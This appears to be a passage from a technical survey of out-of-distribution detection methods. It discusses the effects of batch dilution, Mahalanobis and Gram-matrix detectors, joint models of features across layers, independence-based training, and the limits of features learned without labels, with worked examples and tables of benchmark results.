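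Mixing ID inputs into a batch weakens its correlations in proportion to the share of inputs that are still OOD. If a share ε of the batch comes from Q, the rest comes from P, and both have the same marginals, a correlation of ρ under Q becomes ερ in the batch. The sample size needed to detect a weak correlation is roughly inversely proportional to its square. With 5% false alarms and 5% misses, detecting a correlation of 0.5 between two known features takes about 40 inputs if all of them are OOD. If only a tenth are OOD, the correlation drops to 0.05 and detecting it takes about 4,300 inputs, including about 430 OOD ones.

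Dilution affects tests on marginals too. The table gives the share of shifts that Rabanser and colleagues detected with separate tests on classifier outputs and with joint tests on encoder outputs.

| Share of inputs shifted | Separate, 100 inputs | Joint, 100 inputs | Separate, 1,000 inputs | Joint, 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
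| 100% | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

They suggest that a detector of individual outliers might work better when only 10% of the inputs have shifted. Its score for an OOD input does not depend on how many other OOD inputs are in the batch. In the weak setting at Trendyol, drift affected less than 0.6% of the rows, and neither MMD nor the other large-scale joint test could detect it reliably.

The batch normalisation test was less affected by dilution. In the results below, the model was trained on CIFAR-10, and training images filled the rest of each batch. PixelCNN++ is an autoregressive model.

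| Test images in batch | RealNVP, SVHN | RealNVP, ImageNet | PixelCNN++, SVHN | PixelCNN++, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

With RealNVP, the test reached an AUROC of 0.92 when about ten of the 64 images in a batch were house numbers. But this was easier than detecting OOD images in practice, because the experiment compared OOD images from partly OOD batches with ID images from entirely ID batches. In a real mixed batch, the OOD images would alter the normalisation for every image, so the test would probably flag some of the ID images too.

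Batches of ordinary inputs can also look anomalous if the inputs resemble one another. Zhang and colleagues shuffled each dataset before dividing it into batches, so their ID batches contained varied images. Consecutive video frames vary much less, and a covariance test would probably flag them even if every frame were familiar. Rabanser and colleagues left for future work the case where successive inputs are strongly correlated. For such data, an engineer would at least need to set the threshold using ID batches ordered in the same way as the inputs in deployment.

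## Joint behaviour of features inside classifiers and language models

A classifier turns each input into a vector of activations before it assigns a label. In ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the vector from the penultimate layer has 512 coordinates, and many detectors use them as features. An engineer can treat these features as independent or model how they vary together.

### Mahalanobis distance

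The simplest joint model is a normal distribution. If the training features have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an input x is

d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Under the fitted distribution, −log p(x) is half of d² plus a constant. The matrix Σ contains the covariance of every pair of features. Keeping only its diagonal, which holds the variances, reduces d² to a sum of per-feature scores, each the square of a standardised feature.

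Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The full distance is then (x₁² − 1.6x₁x₂ + x₂²)/0.36.

| Input | Diagonal distance | Full distance | Training inputs at least as far by the full distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4.4 | 11% |
| (2, −2) | 8 | 40 | 2 in a billion |

The diagonal distance is the same for both inputs, but the full distance is nine times larger for the one that breaks the correlation. Most OOD inputs are less extreme. If their correlation is −0.8 and their variances are unchanged, the full distance has an AUROC of 0.70 and the diagonal distance has exactly 0.5. The earlier example had five pairs with inverted features, so the joint likelihood combined five such differences and reached an AUROC of 0.95.

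In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the usual distance-based score for classifiers, which computes a mean for each class and scores an input by its distance to the nearest one. The class means already capture some dependence between features. Suppose one class is centred on (2, 2) and another on (−2, −2), each with independent features of variance 1. The input (2, −2) has a squared distance of 16 from both centres, although its first value is typical of the first class and its second value is typical of the second. Even with a diagonal covariance matrix, therefore, the score is not a sum of separate scores for each feature.

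### What the distance misses

Whitening replaces the features with uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1. In the two-feature example, these could be

u = (x₁ + x₂)/1.90 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/0.63,

and the full distance is simply u² + v². For the input (2, −2), u is 0 and v is 6.3. The division by 0.63 makes the detector sensitive to broken correlations, because it magnifies differences between features that rarely differ in training.

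But the distance is now a sum with one term per whitened coordinate, so its average under Q depends only on the means and variances of those coordinates. Suppose that under Q, u and v still have mean 0 and variance 1 but have a correlation of 0.9. The average distance is still 2, as in training, and the distance has an AUROC of 0.44. Flagging inputs for which u and v are nearly equal would give an AUROC of 0.81. The same problem arose with the hundred weakly correlated features. They were already white under P, so their Mahalanobis distance was the sum of squares, which had an AUROC of 0.47.

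In the original features, the correlation of 0.9 between u and v changes the variances from 1 each to 1.54 and 0.46. On average, the distance can therefore miss even a change in the marginals.

### Full covariance in practice

Li and colleagues tested whether modelling correlations between features helps OOD detection on real activations. They fitted a normal distribution to each class's penultimate-layer features in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then gradually replaced the shared covariance matrix with the identity matrix. The fit to ID data steadily worsened, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the training set, steadily improved.

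The identity matrix discards the variances as well as the correlations, so this does not show whether the correlations themselves were harmful. A comparison with a diagonal matrix of the estimated variances would separate the two effects.

One likely reason for the result is that whitening gives every direction equal weight, including the many that are irrelevant to a particular shift. If OOD inputs move 32 of 512 whitened coordinates by one standard deviation each, the distance over all 512 has an AUROC of about 0.75, while the distance over only those 32 has an AUROC of about 0.98. If the relevant directions tend to have high variance, the identity matrix does better because it gives low-variance directions less weight.

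Li and colleagues found a gain of this kind when they used OOD data to select directions. They ran a principal component analysis on ID and OOD features together and kept between 32 and 256 components, whichever number worked best. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average across four ImageNet classifiers. However, the components chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so an engineer cannot choose them without knowing the shift in advance.

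Relative Mahalanobis distance is designed to remove irrelevant directions using only ID data. It subtracts the distance under a single normal distribution fitted to all classes pooled from the plain Mahalanobis distance. Directions that do not distinguish the classes have similar variances in the class-conditional and pooled models, so their contributions nearly cancel. In the ImageNet-OOD experiments, it improved on the plain distance for ResNets but made little difference or did worse for vision transformers.

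### Products of activations

Sastry and Oore proposed a detector that uses products of activations directly. Each channel in a convolutional layer produces a grid of activations, one per image position. For each layer, the detector computes a Gram matrix whose entry (i, j) is the product of channels i and j summed over positions. The diagonal entries are sums of squares for single channels, and the off-diagonal entries show which channels are active at the same positions.

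For example, suppose two channels have the activations 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0 at four positions in one image, and 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1 in another. Both diagonal entries are 2 for each image, but the off-diagonal entry is 2 for the first image and 0 for the second. One image is enough to compute this entry because it sums over many positions, much as the whiteness tests pool many pairs of pixels.

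The detector stores the smallest and largest value of each entry among the training images of each class. It then adds up how far a new image's entries fall outside the ranges for its predicted class. The full method also raises the activations to several powers before multiplying them.

A layer with 512 channels has 512 diagonal entries and 130,816 distinct off-diagonal ones. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and a new ID value has a 2/501 probability of falling outside the range of 500 earlier ones. About 520 entries in such a layer will therefore be out of range by chance for an ordinary image. The detector also checks each entry separately, so it can miss unusual combinations.

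*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports results for many detectors on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. The table gives average AUROCs over near-OOD and far-OOD datasets. Maximum softmax probability is the classifier's confidence in its predicted label.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
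|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.898 | 0.786 | 0.879 | 0.816 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.879 | 0.658 | 0.705 | 0.667 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.914 | 0.820 | 0.862 | 0.826 |
| kNN | 0.922 | 0.817 | 0.893 | 0.826 |
| Gram matrices | 0.674 | 0.661 | 0.700 | 0.725 |

The Gram detector did worse than the classifier's own confidence on all four benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.517 on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100. The benchmark does not score diagonal and off-diagonal entries separately, so the poor results may come less from the pairwise products than from the way the detector combines them.

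Joint modelling can still work well on these features. Relative Mahalanobis distance and kNN both use all the coordinates together, and both beat the classifier's confidence on at least three of the four benchmarks. Plain Mahalanobis distance uses the same features as the relative version, so the large performance gap between them comes from how they weight directions.

### Following an input through the layers

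A detector can also look for unusual combinations of activations across layers. Adding up one score per layer, as Dauncey and colleagues did with gradient norms, ignores whether those scores normally occur together. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Distribution across Representation Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, model the layers jointly in three steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the ID activations of each selected layer, so that each activation vector belongs, with some probability, to one of K clusters.
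2. Count how often ID inputs move from each cluster in one layer to each cluster in the next, and convert the counts into transition probabilities.
3. Score a new input by its joint density over all the layers, adding up the contributions of every possible path through the clusters.

If zᵢ is the cluster in layer i, the density is

p(x₁, …, xₘ) = Σ_z p(z₁) p(x₁ | z₁) × p(z₂ | z₁) p(x₂ | z₂) × … × p(zₘ | zₘ₋₁) p(xₘ | zₘ).

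Four layers with 50 clusters each have 6.25 million possible paths. The forward algorithm, a standard method for hidden Markov models, avoids listing them by carrying one total per cluster from each layer to the next. The transitions then need only 7,500 multiplications.

As with the dog breeds, activations in neighbouring layers are independent given their clusters but dependent overall. Suppose each layer has two equally common clusters, A and B, and 90% of ID inputs stay in the same cluster from one layer to the next. The path from A to A has probability 0.45 and the path from A to B has 0.05. A model that treated the layers as independent would assign each path a probability of 0.25.

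The Mahalanobis detector is a special case that uses the nearest cluster in each layer and ignores the transitions. It can model correlations within each layer, but combines the layers by adding their scores. Its original version also needs OOD data to learn each layer's weight.

Xu and colleagues compared their detector with five others on 35 combinations of network, training data and OOD data, using three networks in all. Their detector had the best AUROC, or tied for it, in 30 of them. In fifteen combinations the OOD data was artificial noise, which their detector identified almost perfectly. The table gives four harder cases. The modified Mahalanobis detector in the table is a version that needs no OOD data.

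| Network and training data | OOD images | Softmax confidence | Modified Mahalanobis | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.910 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN (scenes) | 0.756 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | LSUN | 0.737 | 0.648 | 0.774 |
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.819 | 0.894 | 0.970 |

Modelling transitions may contribute little to the gains. In the two-cluster example, the rare path lowers the log-likelihood by log 9, or about 2.2 nats. The log-density of 512 independent normal features has a standard deviation of 16 nats, which would easily hide such a difference. More clusters allow larger penalties, but they also describe each layer better than a single normal distribution per class. The experiments compare the joint model with single layers, not with the same mixtures without transitions, so they cannot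 separate the two effects.

Xu and colleagues observed that ID inputs spread over many paths between two blocks of a ResNet, while OOD images of house numbers concentrated on a few. This concentration does not by itself lower an input's likelihood. If those few paths are common in training, the OOD inputs will score as more normal than many ID inputs. A detector that examines inputs in batches could use the concentration as evidence that they are OOD.

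### Assuming that features are independent

Mondal and colleagues assume independence to make feature design manageable. Their framework, which they first published in 2025, looks for a random transformation of the activations Z into new features Z̃ that separate ID from OOD inputs. If Y says whether an input is ID or OOD, the transformation minimises

−KL(Q̃‖P̃) − KL(P̃‖Q̃) + α [I(Z; Z̃) − β I(Z̃; Y)],

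where P̃ and Q̃ are the distributions of Z̃ for ID and OOD inputs, and I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first two terms reward separation. The bracket penalises retaining details of Z but rewards retaining information about Y.

Optimising this over distributions of hundreds of coordinates would be very hard. They therefore assume that an input's coordinates are independent of one another, both for ID inputs and for OOD inputs, and that the transformation handles each coordinate separately. Both total correlations are then zero, and each KL divergence is a sum over coordinates, so the problem splits into one problem per coordinate, involving only one-dimensional distributions.

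The information terms do not split as cleanly across coordinates. Ten coordinates might each carry 0.2 bits about Y, for a total of 2 bits, but a yes-or-no label contains at most 1 bit. Solving the coordinates separately therefore counts shared information more than once.

The best transformation depends on the assumed OOD distribution. If activations are normally distributed for both ID and OOD inputs, it flattens large values when α is high, much like an existing detector that clips them. If OOD activations have heavier tails, it also sets small values to zero. Mondal and colleagues approximate all these shapes with one seven-parameter piecewise linear function, which they apply to every coordinate. They then feed the transformed vector to the classifier's last layer and use the energy as the score.

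This detector averaged 0.914 on CIFAR-10, 0.806 on CIFAR-100, 0.896 on ImageNet-200 and 0.890 on ImageNet-1K, and was the only one in the top three on every benchmark. Its seven parameters were tuned on OOD validation images, as OpenOOD prescribes. For the two ImageNet benchmarks, these images came from one of the five datasets used for testing.

The result shows that assuming independence can help in designing a detector even if the assumption is false. It is weaker evidence for the claim that dependence between activations does not matter, because the energy can still respond to some changes in dependence. Each class output is a weighted sum of transformed activations, but the energy combines these outputs non-linearly.

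### Training ID and OOD features to be independent

Two methods from 2022 instead train a network to make the features of ID images independent of those of OOD images. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Optimization*, pair ID and OOD feature vectors and penalise statistical dependence between them. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Conditional Kernel Independence Model*, apply the penalty separately to each ID class. They call their method Conditional-i and the earlier one HOOD.

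| Method | What it treats as independent |
|---|---|
| Mondal and colleagues | Coordinates of one input's features, given that it is ID or given that it is OOD |
| HOOD | The whole feature vector of an ID image and that of an OOD image |
| Conditional-i | The same two vectors, within each ID class |

Neither HOOD nor Conditional-i makes the coordinates of one input independent, so the result about summed scores does not apply to them.

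Both measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which compares similarities. For N pairs, one matrix K contains the similarity of every two ID vectors, and another matrix L contains the similarity of every two OOD vectors. The estimate is

tr(K H L H)/(N − 1)²,

where H subtracts row and column averages. It is large when pairs with similar ID vectors also tend to have similar OOD vectors. With a suitable similarity function, the true criterion is zero exactly when the vectors are independent.

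The stated motivation for both methods is to remove dependence, but there may be none to remove. If a training batch pairs ID and OOD images at random, their features are independent whatever the network computes. The estimate is still positive in a finite batch. With a similarity of 1 between identical vectors, its average is approximately

(1 − a)(1 − b)/N,

where a and b are the average similarities within the ID and OOD vectors. Training can lower this value by making the vectors within either group more alike. In Conditional-i, this would tighten each ID class or gather the OOD images together, and either could help detection. Artificial OOD images could be an exception, if each one is paired with the ID image it came from.

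The table compares the two methods to outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give uncertain predictions on OOD images. All the AUROCs come from Wang and colleagues.

| Training data | OOD training data | Outlier exposure | HOOD | Conditional-i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Real | 0.898 | 0.898 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-100 | Artificial | 0.834 | 0.831 | 0.837 |
| ImageNet | Real | 0.815 | 0.843 | 0.868 |
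| ImageNet | Artificial | 0.741 | 0.802 | 0.812 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | Real | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | Artificial | 0.862 | 0.925 | 0.931 |

On CIFAR-100, real OOD data mattered far more than the choice of method. On ImageNet, Conditional-i had a clear advantage, partly from its test score, which measures how strongly an input's features overlap with the training features of the best-matching class. On the network trained with the penalty, this score reached 0.868, compared with 0.812 for softmax confidence. On an ordinary classifier, it reached only 0.693, below softmax confidence at 0.730.

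### Text classifiers and language models

The 20 Newsgroups experiments used a small recurrent network that classifies messages by topic. The OOD data included film reviews, restaurant reviews and image captions. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.65 and softmax confidence had 0.84, so modelling the covariance of the features did not help there either.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a pre-trained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it reached 96% accuracy on ID sentences. They then gave it sentence pairs from SNLI, which come from image captions, and from QNLI, which come from questions about Wikipedia. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ID inputs, softmax confidence failed to detect 96% of SNLI pairs and 83% of QNLI pairs. Flagging inputs at random at the same rate would miss 95%. However, SNLI uses the same three labels as the training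 data, so a confident answer on it may well be correct.

The BART experiment used only the model's outputs, and the newsgroups experiment did not include a diagonal version of the distance, so neither shows whether a joint model of the activations would outperform a per-feature one.

A full covariance matrix is harder to estimate in large language models. For a layer with 4,096 coordinates, a diagonal model needs 4,096 variances, while a full covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A text provides one activation vector per token, so a 500-token text gives only 500 vectors, too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix. Neighbouring tokens are also related, which makes the effective sample even smaller.

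An engineer can test whether a detector uses dependence between features by collecting the activation vectors of many ID texts and shuffling each coordinate separately across the texts. This preserves every marginal exactly but destroys the dependence between coordinates. A summed per-feature score has the same average on the shuffled vectors as on the originals, while a useful joint score should separate them. This test does not show whether real OOD texts differ from ID texts in the same way.

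### Unusual features and OOD inputs

Li and colleagues (2025) object that detectors built on learned features measure whether an input's representation is unusual, rather than whether the input came from another distribution. A classifier learns the features it needs to separate its own classes, and these may not distinguish an OOD input from an ID one. The objection applies whether or not the detector models dependence between features.

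They demonstrated this with a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its features separated cats from vehicles but not from dogs, which were absent from training. The Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, although the classifier was 95% accurate on the three classes it was trained on.

To estimate how common the problem is, they trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features and tested it on held-out inputs. They treated the gap between its AUROC and 1 as an error that no feature-based detector can avoid. On ImageNet-OOD, the gap was over 0.05 even for a very large DINOv2 model.

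This estimate is too pessimistic in principle, because a linear classifier only computes a weighted sum of features. For the two bits that always agree under Q, every such sum has an AUROC of 0.5, but checking whether the bits match gives 0.75. The gap is therefore unavoidable only for linear scores. Training a non-linear classifier on the same features could show how much of the gap comes from dependence.

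Li and colleagues also consider several common remedies:

- **Combining scores.** Adding Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence helped some models on images of textures, but had no clear advantage on the other two OOD datasets.
- **Modelling uncertainty about the network's parameters.** This uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate, yet OOD inputs do not become any less common.
- **Adding an "unseen" class.** A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as unseen examples recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters or mice, which resembled its ID class of porcupines.
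- **Outlier exposure.** It improved detection on most datasets with new classes, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions.

They extend the objection to density models. Suppose dogs and cats are equally common in the training data, but there are 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will give a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat. These probabilities are accurate, but they don't help detect animals that are neither dogs nor cats.

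A better fit can make detection worse. Suppose a feature is normal with variance 1, and its mean is 0 for ID inputs and 2 for OOD inputs. Scoring inputs by the correct ID density gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model with its mean far below zero fits the ID data badly, but it ranks inputs by the feature's value, which gives an AUROC of 0.92, the best possible.

No ID-only score can be best for every shift, so the objection is correct, but this limit applies to any detector built without knowledge of Q, not just those that use features. Mondal and colleagues partly address the objection by making their assumptions about OOD activations explicit, though their detector still depends on those assumptions.

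### Features learned without labels

The second objection is that a network trained without class labels can discard exactly the information that distinguishes ID from OOD inputs, as Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*

Suppose an input consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, such as the person and the expression in a photograph of a face. The network's training task depends only on x₁, while the labels that define the in-distribution (ID) classes depend only on x₂. The proof concerns the most compressed representation that suffices for the training task, which contains no information about x₂ because the task does not need it. This remains true if the training photographs are selected by expression, because expression carries no information about the person.

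If OOD inputs differ only in x₂, the features have the same joint distribution for ID and OOD inputs. Every detector that uses only the features therefore has an AUROC of 0.5, even if it models the dependence between them perfectly.

Yang and colleagues tested how close this comes to happening in practice by randomly holding out a quarter of a dataset's classes as OOD. They call this adjacent OOD detection, because ID and OOD images can be almost identical apart from the label. SimCLR uses no labels and trains a network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image.

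| Detector | Facial expressions | Car models | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels, softmax confidence | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR features, Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| SimCLR features, kNN | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| Diffusion model, reconstruction error | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |

The Mahalanobis distance and kNN both use the features jointly, but they barely beat chance on faces and cars. Labels helped considerably, though even the classifier that used them was far from reliable.

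The theorem has narrower consequences than the paper's title may suggest, because real networks need not compress their inputs as far as the proof assumes, and labels are rarely completely independent of the training task. Yang and colleagues cover partial dependence with Fano's inequality, which bounds the error in guessing a label. With seven equally common expressions, the error rate is at least 86% if the features carry no information about expression, and at least 34% if they carry one bit. This bound applies to identifying the expression, so it only indirectly indicates how well a detector could do.

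The proof also does not apply to a normalising flow, whose latents keep all the information in the image.

Features learned without labels can also work well when OOD images differ more obviously. SimCLR did well on far-OOD datasets and reasonably well on held-out CIFAR classes, and the likelihood of DINOv2 representations separated ImageNet from four other datasets. Yang and colleagues accept such detectors where adjacent OOD inputs are unlikely or harmless. For example, a system that only detects whether any disease is present can safely treat a new disease as a familiar one. For other uses, they suggest adding a small number of labels, but it is not yet known how many are needed.
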